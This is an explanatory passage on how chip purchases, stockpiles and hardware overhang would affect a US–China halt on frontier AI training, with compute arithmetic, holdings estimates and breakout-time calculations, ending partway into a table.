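# Chip purchases and stockpiling by a rival during a frontier AI training halt

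## Training halts, AI chips and how chip holdings are counted

A training halt is an agreement between rival powers to stop training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a stated amount of computation. Proposals usually start with the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work. Chips matter to such an agreement because training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, and a country that has stopped training can still acquire them. It can buy them openly, make them at home, smuggle them in, or rent the use of chips in someone else's data centre. A rival that sees this has to decide whether it is a breach, ordinary business, or preparation for the end of the halt. The answer depends on what exactly the halt forbids and what the chips could do, and both can be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic.

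### What AI chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's H100 was the most common one in 2023 and 2024. Google has its own line, the TPU, and Huawei makes the Ascend series in China. A large model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nearly all the computing done with it consists of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip does thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor.

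Training sets a model's weights. The chips pass a batch of text or other data through the model, compare the output with the right answer, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly. They repeat this many thousands of times, and for a large model, thousands of chips must work in step for weeks or months. During inference, the finished model answers requests and its weights stay the same. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular service answers requests around the clock.

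Training and running a model consist of the same multiplications, so the same chip can usually do both. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute that tracks computing power, the major developers now both train and run their models with 8-bit numbers, a coarse but fast format that stores each number in eight binary digits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing to run models for its roughly one billion users and the other half for research and training, which had taken the larger share in 2024. An outsider could not have worked out that split by counting OpenAI's chips.

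The overlap between training and inference chips has limits. Large training runs need fast links between chips, and the US export controls of October 2022 covered the speed of those links as well as arithmetic speed. Inference is often limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its rules in 2023. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* rates it as arguably better than the H100 at inference. A buyer who acquires H20s during a halt probably plans to serve users with them, but the purpose of buying H100s or Nvidia's newer B200s is much harder to tell.

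### The arithmetic of a training run

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total for a run follows from four quantities:

FLOP in a run = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of time in use × duration

Speed here means a chip's peak number of operations per second in a given number format. A run never reaches the peak on the specification sheet, because chips spend part of it waiting for data or for one another. Utilisation, the share of time that chips are in use, adjusts for this.

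At 8-bit precision, one H100 can do at most about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them at 50% utilisation, which is realistic but on the optimistic side, do 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. Peak speed usually falls in proportion as the number format gets longer, so with 16-bit numbers the smaller run would take about two weeks and the larger one about four years.

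The four quantities trade off against each other. A developer who cannot wait two years can finish in about a week by using a hundred times as many chips, if the larger cluster keeps the same utilisation.

### What a halt would forbid

The most detailed published draft agreement for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation whose researchers think that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower threshold in a week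 and the upper one in two years.

The upper line is low compared with existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and neither was the largest model of 2025. Under the draft, a developer could keep running such models but could not train a new one of the same size. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also expect that better algorithms and data will allow a run of 10^24 FLOP to produce a stronger model some years from now than it does today. The parties could move both lines during the negotiations or later, and a different halt might well set them elsewhere.

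Training ceilings of this kind, whatever their level, limit the product of the four quantities in the formula, and only for training. A million H100s in a warehouse with the power off have zero utilisation, so they add no FLOP to any training run. A million H100s that answer users' questions all day also add none. If a halt consists only of a ceiling on training, a party can double its stock of chips every year and remain as far from the ceiling as a party that has bought none. Staying under the ceiling therefore doesn't show whether a party has acted in good faith toward the other side.

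Scher and colleagues recognize this gap and propose separate rules for the chips, which would bring the great majority of them under tracking and monitoring. Their reason is that inspectors enforcing a training ceiling must be able to tell whether a cluster is running an old model or training a new one. They think inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to do this until engineers had built tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware.

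No two governments have agreed to halt frontier AI training. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI, which the White House announced on 25 September as a forum to "exchange views on risks and benefits", along with a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced the two texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary, with the American one using "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one using "AI". In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of comparing ways to test advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He also thought the two countries should have no illusions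 about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to an Anadolu report published as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). None of these stated aims concerns slowing AI development or buying chips.

### Who holds the chips

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count means little, so analysts convert stocks of chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's tally has nearly 1.5 million of the slower H20s going to Chinese buyers, which come to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents.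 Epoch AI regards the conversion as approximate and as most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed. The unit is therefore decent for a training halt but poor for judging how much inference a country can support.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and American companies owned most of them. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google ranks first with about 5 million, a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of those are its own TPUs, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI calculated that these five companies together held 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% at the start of 2024. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia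 chips, had about 850,000. A national total for the United States is harder to find. The closest figure is in the essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which uses Epoch AI's data and attributes around 16 million of the 20 million to cloud companies headquartered in the US.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total on Epoch AI's count. The New York Times put the number at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to the newsletter *Weekly*. Epoch AI's 5% leaves out chips that smugglers brought into China as well as chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk tried to count everything, and arrived at the following estimates:

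| Source of China's computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk author independently estimated how much computing power China's models must need and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, though ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude. Legal purchases appear in company accounts, so the estimate for them has a narrow range. The estimate for smuggled chips, which a suspicious rival would most want to know about, is much less certain. The top of ChinaTalk's range is about seven times the bottom, and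 Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The size of the American lead depends on the unit and on which ways of obtaining chips are counted. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected 14.3 million accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one that counts every chip equally regardless of speed. Measured in H100-equivalents, the American cloud companies have 16 million and Chinese companies own 1.16 million, a ratio of about fourteen to one. The ratio falls to just under six to one with ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for China, but that comparison counts chips twice if an American company owns them and a Chinese company rents them. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether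 one of them had pulled ahead during a halt, each citing credible figures.

In the United States too, the companies that use AI chips are not always the ones that own them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (range 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic about 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). Both rent nearly all of this capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A register of chip owners would therefore list the cloud companies but miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the developers that a halt would most need to bind.

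These figures describe the end of 2025, and the stock has been growing fast. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Nvidia alone shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The figures also count chips at delivery rather than at first use. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. Some chips are therefore always idle in ordinary commerce. Epoch AI reckons that CoreWeave ended 2025 with about 79,000 processors waiting for electrical power. But a chip of this kind costs $30,000 to $40,000 or more, and Epoch AI argues that a company that stored a whole quarter's purchases would tie up billions of dollars for no return, so commercial buyers try to keep the wait short. If a party to a halt left new chips idle for a year or more,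 ordinary commercial delays would not explain it, and the other side would start to suspect a hardware overhang, which is computing power that piles up unused for training until the halt ends.

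## How a growing chip stock creates a hardware overhang

Chips that answer users' questions during a halt add to the overhang just as stockpiled chips do, because their owner can move them to training once the halt ends. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progresses, gives the standard picture of what would follow. In this picture, a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely. Because chips improve and multiply during the ban, developers could then train with far more computing power than anyone had used before it. Capabilities would climb very fast, perhaps in one jump, until they were back on their earlier trend.

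A growing chip stock can also change the balance between the two powers if one buys faster than the other. A halt can produce this change without a jump in the size of the largest possible training run, and vice versa.

### The absolute jump

The size of the jump follows from compound growth. If the stock of chips multiplies by g every year and the halt lasts T years, then

largest run after the halt = largest run before the halt × g^T

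A chip stock that triples every year for two years therefore allows a training run 3 × 3 = 9 times larger. Suppose the largest run before the halt used 100,000 H100-equivalents at half their peak speed for 100 days, or about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, a developer with the same share of the world's chips would have 900,000 H100-equivalents and could do 7.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, provided its engineers could keep the larger cluster equally busy.

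Tripling is realistic for a good year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. Epoch AI's latest measurement, published by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You on 29 October 2026, covers the flow of new chips instead of the stock. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

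The stock is the sum of past sales minus the chips that have worn out, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth approaches the same rate. At that rate, a two-year halt multiplies the largest possible training run by 6.25 and a five-year halt multiplies it by almost 100. The five-year figure is doubtful because sales may not keep growing that fast. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 2.5-fold growth in computing power requires spending to nearly double annually, and spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Nobody can predict the jump after a halt of a decade or more, which is the kind Scher and colleagues have in mind.

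The formula also holds constant two things that could change, which are how many of the chips are in one place and what share of the stock one developer can get. Large runs need closely linked chips, so the size of the biggest data centre may matter more than the world total, and it has been growing faster. According to Epoch AI, the record was about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and it has doubled every seven months since Elon Musk's xAI set a new record with its Colossus 1 data centre in 2024. Two years at that pace would multiply it almost elevenfold. One developer's share of the stock could also grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 for all purposes. A government that wanted the largest possible run might give one developer a much larger share of the national stock than any company gets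 in a market. If the share doubled, a ninefold jump would become an eighteenfold one.

### The relative shift

Suppose one power has 10 units of computing power and its rival has 2. The leader stops buying when the halt begins, and the rival doubles its stock every year. After one year the rival has 4 units and after two years it has 8, while the leader still has 10. Neither side has trained anything, yet the leader's advantage has shrunk from five to one to 1.25 to one. The number of years until the rival draws level is

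log(starting ratio) ÷ log(rival's yearly growth ÷ leader's yearly growth)

which here is log 5 ÷ log 2, or about two years and four months. If both sides had tripled their stocks every year instead, the ratio would have stayed at five to one and each side would have had a ninefold absolute jump available at the end.

If the United States and China both kept buying chips at recent rates during a halt, the gap between them would not close. By the New York Times's count, the stock that Chinese companies own grew about 2.2-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock grew faster than that in 2025. If American cloud companies tripled their stocks every year and Chinese companies continued at 2.2-fold, the American lead would widen from about fourteen to one to roughly twenty-six to one in two years. But if American companies stopped buying and Chinese companies continued at the same rate,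 the Chinese companies would catch up in a little under three and a half years. If the American lead were six to one, as ChinaTalk's broader count implies, they would catch up in about two years and four months.

The gap is just as wide between individual sites. In a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Ben Cottier estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. A leader with a margin this wide could stop buying chips for a year or so without losing much, but it would lose too much of its lead if it stopped for the length of a serious halt and the rival kept buying.

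### Old chips

Each chip that goes out of use reduces the overhang, but how long chips last is disputed. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, estimates a useful life of one to three years, while companies write off the cost of chips over five to six. He relies partly on an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that a chip in use 60% to 70% of the time survives one or two years, and three at most, because of heat and electrical stress. He also points to obsolescence, since Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100.

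Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports that the investment research firm Alpine Macro takes the opposite view. Its analysts found that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. They also say software updates have made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally. Google's old TPUs are hard to reconcile with a physical limit of three years, so the three-year figure probably describes how long chips stay competitive more than how long they work.

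A three-year-old chip is obsolete for a cloud company when a newer one would earn more from the same electricity and floor space, but it still does as many operations per second as it did when it was new. A government willing to pay the power bill could keep it for a large training run after a halt. A chip that stays switched off should also avoid most of the heat and electrical stress behind the Google engineer's estimate.

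Even a short chip lifespan barely slows a fast-growing stock, because most of the chips are new. If the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old make up only one twenty-seventh of it, or under 4%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly reports that Nvidia's new flagship chips come to account for most of its installed computing power within three years. Ageing matters much more once purchases level off, because the stock then can't exceed the last few years' purchases, however long the halt lasts.

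### Better algorithms

Better training methods could also make the first models after a halt stronger, independently of hardware. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years of a halt, reaching the same capability would by then take one ninth as many FLOP. With a chip stock nine times larger as well, a developer could train a model that would have taken 81 times the FLOP of the largest pre-halt run using the old methods. Progress can also come in large jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the necessary FLOP by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress.

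Unlike extra chips, better algorithms have an effect during the halt. Under the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a permitted run two years into the halt could match a run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. That is roughly twice the training compute Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, so by then the halt would allow new models stronger than some it had initially ruled out. This is a large part of why the draft bans some research as well as large training runs.

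The threefold rate might not continue during a halt, however, because developers find better methods mainly by experiment, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP would rule out testing new methods at the scale of a frontier model, though researchers could still run any number of small experiments below the draft's monitoring threshold. Some of what they learned would not carry over to larger runs.

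### Would chips keep accumulating during a halt?

The calculations so far hold only if buyers keep acquiring chips after the halt begins, and AI Impacts doubts that they would do so at the same rate. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for Google's TPUs, so stopping AI progress should reduce orders for both and leave less money for designing their successors. Chip factories are expensive and take years to build, so a manufacturer that expected weak demand would not build them. The overhang would then be smaller than at the old growth rate, or might hardly appear.

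But chips have uses other than training. A halt on training leaves inference legal, and use of existing models could keep growing for years. Evidence since AI Impacts published its argument at the end of 2023 mostly supports this answer. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. It lists smaller developers, companies that serve freely available models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements among the likely users of the rest. About half of Google's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put half of Meta's AI chips in the recommendation systems behind its feeds and ads.

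These figures allow a rough estimate of how much demand a halt would remove directly. If the other four leading developers spent about half of their 2025 computing on research and training, as OpenAI did, that work took up less than a quarter of the world's AI chips. Smaller developers train models too, so this estimate rounds the share up to a quarter. A halt would free those chips for inference and other uses, expanding the capacity for those uses by a third. If those uses were growing 2.5-fold a year, they would absorb the extra capacity in about four months, and buyers would then need new chips again. In that case the halt would delay purchases briefly and have little effect on the eventual stock.

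The estimate's weak point is its assumption that inference would keep growing without better models, because better models drove much of the recent growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI attributes the surge in demand to coding and to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The hourly price of renting AI chips also rose about 30% that year, probably because demand exceeded supply. Inference could still grow during a halt as customers learn to use existing models. Nobody knows by how much, because nobody has seen what demand for AI would be if people did not expect it to improve.

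Chip purchases also depend on investors' expectations. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI computing power, so a few boards decide most purchases. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* included a projection that the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors, who could quickly lose interest if governments announced that the next generation of models was not coming. AI Impacts makes a similar point about start-ups, whose funding depends on the promise of future products.

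Orders could therefore fall by more than the chips devoted to training would suggest, but the stock can still grow while orders fall. If the stock tripled in 2025 and reached 20 million H100-equivalents, buyers added about 13 million that year. The table shows a two-year halt starting at the end of 2025 under four assumptions about purchases. The last column assumes that every chip stops working after three years, which removes the chips bought before 2025.

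| Purchases during the halt | Stock after two years (million H100-equivalents) | Growth of the stock | Growth if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 137 | 6.8 times | 6.5 times |
| Stay at the 2025 level | 47 | 2.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Fall by a quarter | 40 | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Fall by half | 33 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

If chip purchases stop growing, the overhang is several times smaller, but it disappears only if purchases collapse. A market crash could cause commercial purchases to collapse, but it would be much less likely to stop a government that was buying chips because its rival might be doing the same. Alpine Macro analysts also describe Chinese demand as far beyond what domestic producers can supply. AI Impacts is therefore right that a halt would probably slow the growth of the chip stock, possibly by a lot. Even on fairly pessimistic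 assumptions, though, the overhang would still be about twofold after two years. The shift in the balance between rivals could be of any size because it depends on who keeps buying.

### A return to the old trend

Some people accept that chips would accumulate during a halt but don't think the resulting jump in capabilities is a reason to avoid one. In the AI Impacts picture, capabilities after the ban climb back to the trend they would have followed anyway, so the world never has more powerful AI than it would have had without the halt, and for several years it has less.

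On current numbers, the largest training run after a two-year halt might still fall short of the pre-halt trend. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, although it has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. At that rate, the largest run would have grown 16- to 25-fold over two years without a halt, while a chip stock that triples yearly would grow ninefold. Training runs have outgrown the world's chip stock because leading developers have taken a rising share of it, which they can't do forever. To return fully to the old trend, a developer would need to roughly double or triple its share as soon as the halt ended.

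The harm would then come from the suddenness of the change. A ninefold increase, equal to 16 to 19 months of ordinary growth, would arrive in one step. Without a halt, developers would have trained and released several models of intermediate size in that time, and safety researchers would have studied each before the next appeared. AI Impacts lists having less time with the newest models as one harm of an overhang, along with society having less time to get used to each level of capability.

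In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when this drawback outweighs the benefit of waiting. Gan models a laboratory that already has an AI able to do all software engineering and needs 18 months at full speed to build one that beats the top human experts at nearly everything. The laboratory's computing power quadruples every year whether or not it is developing new models, and each quadrupling doubles its research speed. If it pauses for twelve months at the start, it resumes with more chips and moves faster through every later stage. By Gan's formulas, it builds the more capable AI at about month 23, only five months later than it would have without the pause.

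Catching up this quickly can lower the danger or raise it. Gan separates the danger of using a model of a given strength, which adds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model, which depends on how far the laboratory advances. A pause adds months at the current level and removes months at later levels. An early pause can therefore lower the danger, because the current model is relatively safe and the later ones are more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, which starts from a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI, a twelve-month pause at the beginning lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. A pause that starts just before month 13 has no effect on the chance, and later pauses raise it.

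The result depends on Gan's assumption that moving twice as fast to a stronger model makes each month of progress twice as dangerous, so the danger of the whole step stays the same. People worried about overhang would reject this assumption. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more steeply than speed, a fast catch-up could add more danger than the pause removed. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could make AI development extremely fast once the agreement ended. Nobody has been able to measure the danger in the scenario, and its size is that group's judgment, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the 4.7 points.

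A laboratory with a larger stock also doesn't have to use it to go faster. Gan shows that a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original schedule, stage by stage, with one eighth of its computing power instead of the half it would have needed. It could use the difference for safety research. Two rivals coming out of a halt would have to trust each other to do this, lift the ceiling in stages, or limit how many chips each could hold in the first place.

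### The search for earlier overhangs

If pausing a technology usually led to a jump once the pause ended, history should contain examples. AI Impacts looked for them in several hundred graphs from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a product's cost and output over time, and from its own 21 case studies of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. It searched for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. It counted a match only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a regulation, had caused the pause and if better inputs had driven the recovery. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

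The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers stopped breaking it in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry to other work, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engines improved a great deal in between because the war produced jet engines for aircraft, but these became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. The first jet-powered record, in 1963, began two years of very rapid gains. The record still didn't quite return to its earlier trend, and another pause followed. AI Impacts also notes that few people put money into the record, so a more important technology might have benefited from a similar advance sooner and improved more smoothly.

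The other cases fit less well. The capacity of optical cables paused and then caught up with its trend almost exactly as the theory predicts, but the pause was technical, because the next generation of cable needed three changes to work at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced those that had reached their limits. Prohibition in the United States is a clearer example of a ban that ended completely. It lasted from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general improved and other countries went on brewing and distilling. AI Impacts found no usable price data for alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in costs.

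AI Impacts concluded that overhangs are uncommon and that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause, though it still considers an overhang plausible and bad. Besides lower demand for the input, one reason it gives is that governments rarely lift restrictions completely. For example, American scientists suspended recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and allowed them again a year later under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the suspension. The other reason is that a ban drives away investors and skilled people, and skilled people take longer to come back.

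These explanations fit a national regulation better than an agreement between rivals. A law stays in force until a legislature repeals it, and the coalition that passed it will usually defend it. A halt between two powers can end the day one of them withdraws, and neither would then have much reason to keep any of its restrictions. The search is also weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. Very few of them contain a pause that came from outside, so most of the sample shows that such pauses are rare but provides little evidence about what happens after one. A reader of the AI Impacts post also commented that progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so a pause creates no overhang, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which would get cheaper during a pause.

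Readers also suggested a case the search had missed, the navies between the world wars. Under the naval treaties that began in 1922, the great powers almost stopped building battleships, while aircraft and aircraft carriers kept improving. The treaties lapsed in 1936, and American naval tonnage then grew from just under 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. The researcher who had done the original search looked at tonnage figures for many countries from 1865 to 2011 and found an apparent overhang in the US Navy, possibly one in the Italian navy, and none in the other great powers' navies.

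The figures turned out to be unreliable. They mix warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and some appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. After consulting a specialist in naval history, the researcher found no series for the period that was accurate to within a factor of two. The American increase can also be explained by the war, since the United States was fighting from December 1941 and would have built a great many ships with or without the earlier treaties. The size of a navy mostly reflects how much of its income a country decides to spend on ships, and a threatened country spends more. The same could be true of chips if a halt broke down in a crisis, and the two powers' spending might then matter more than their stockpiles.

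## Breakout time from a chip stock to a banned training run

A government that starts spending heavily when a halt collapses has to wait months or years for new chips and data centres. Until they arrive, it can train only on the chips it already has. Its breakout time is how long it takes from deciding to break the halt to completing a banned training run. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. In an AI halt, breakout time is the most warning the other side can get, and it gets that much only if it notices the breach at once.

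### The time to notice and respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that have both paused, with one behind the other. The follower secretly starts advancing again. Unless the pause is due to end sooner, the leader can restart while it is still ahead only if

time to detect the breach + time to carry out a response < time the follower needs to catch up

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it mostly copies the leader's methods at first and has less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of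 any real country's abilities. The example assumes the leader can restart instantly.

Gan's leader responds by resuming its own research, which protects its position but ends the halt. Scher and colleagues want nobody to build an AI far more capable than people, so under their draft the other parties have to stop the banned run before it finishes. That may be long before the violator has overtaken anyone.

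*AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, uses a different end point. It counts the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, meaning an AI that can improve itself without people or help someone carry out a biological attack. Its author wants this to take two to three years, so that at least one year remains if the estimate is too optimistic, and admits that the one-year figure is arbitrary. A halt could reach the target by limiting chips, models or both. Permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 and some number of chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. The author also believes that AI is only one or two years from full self-improvement at the current pace. If so, a breakout time of two to three years would require going back to weaker models,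 and the essay suggests destroying the weights of the most advanced ones.

People worried about a breach care most about how soon a rival could have a dangerous model, but nobody knows how much training such a model would take. The time to a banned run of a given size is easier to estimate because it depends mainly on chips, buildings and electricity.

### From storage to a working cluster

Before a chip in a warehouse can be used in a large training run, workers have to mount it in a rack inside a building with enough electricity and cooling, and connect it to thousands of others. Engineers then have to test the cluster, replace faulty parts and try out the training code in small runs.

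Supplying the electricity would itself be a large project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 600,000 chips would need about 600 megawatts, about four times the 147 megawatts that the first phase of Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI data centre in Texas, started up with.

If the building already exists, installation takes a few months. Epoch AI, which tracks the largest American sites through satellite images and permits, assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, based on typical projects. This covers the interior work, racks and network. If power or cooling isn't ready by then, Epoch AI assumes a later start. A site that has started operating may still be far from full capacity.

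If there is no building, the wait is much longer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany, excluding planning before approval. Abilene was much faster and had power for its first phase after 13 months. It received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and by December was running about 100,000 GB200s on more than 200 megawatts. At that pace, a single site would take about a year and a half to bring 600 megawatts online. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt.

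A government in a hurry might beat these times, but probably not by much, because companies are already rushing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over the centre's lifetime, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost.

Stored chips therefore save less time than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that chip orders of up to $1 billion take about half a year to arrive, while a data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. An order for 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $18 billion and would probably take longer than half a year, but the buyer could place it during construction. Builders usually have the chips delivered near the end of construction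 anyway. A party with stored chips but no data centre is thus hardly closer to a training run than a party that can still order chips. The stored chips matter to a buyer who expects to be cut off, for instance by export controls.

### The run itself

Suppose a party has 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. That is about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and about half of what Chinese companies owned by Epoch AI's count. At 50% utilisation, and with all the chips installed as one cluster, they do

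600,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 5.9 × 10^20 operations a second

At this speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, takes about 28 minutes, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 19 days.

In practice, nobody could train a model in 28 minutes this way, because the adjustments to a model's weights have to happen one after another. If a run needed 10,000 adjustments, all 600,000 chips would have to finish one and exchange results every sixth of a second. But 15,000 of the chips, a fortieth of the cluster, could do the same run in about 19 hours. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP therefore gives the other side almost no warning when a party has a large working cluster.

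A breach that small would not change much by itself, because the resulting model would have about a quarter of the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. The 19-day run is more worrying because it is slightly larger than the 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP assumed earlier for the largest run before the halt. On that assumption, the violator would have roughly caught up with the old frontier after 19 days, or passed it if training methods had improved in the meantime. To get well ahead on computing power alone, it would need a longer run. In 100 days, the 600,000 chips could do 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP, about six times the old record. The other side would therefore have more than 19 days, but not years, before the largest gains from a breakout arrived.

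### Stored chips and installed chips

The 19-day estimate applies only to chips that are ready to train. Chips that already answer users' requests are nearly ready, because they have power and cooling and their owner can switch them to training. Start-up would add some time, and more if the chips lacked the fast links that large runs need. The chips might also be spread over several sites. If the 600,000 chips were split evenly among ten data centres, one centre working alone would need about 195 days for the same run.

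| Position when the party decides to break the halt | Work left to do | Approximate time to finish 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
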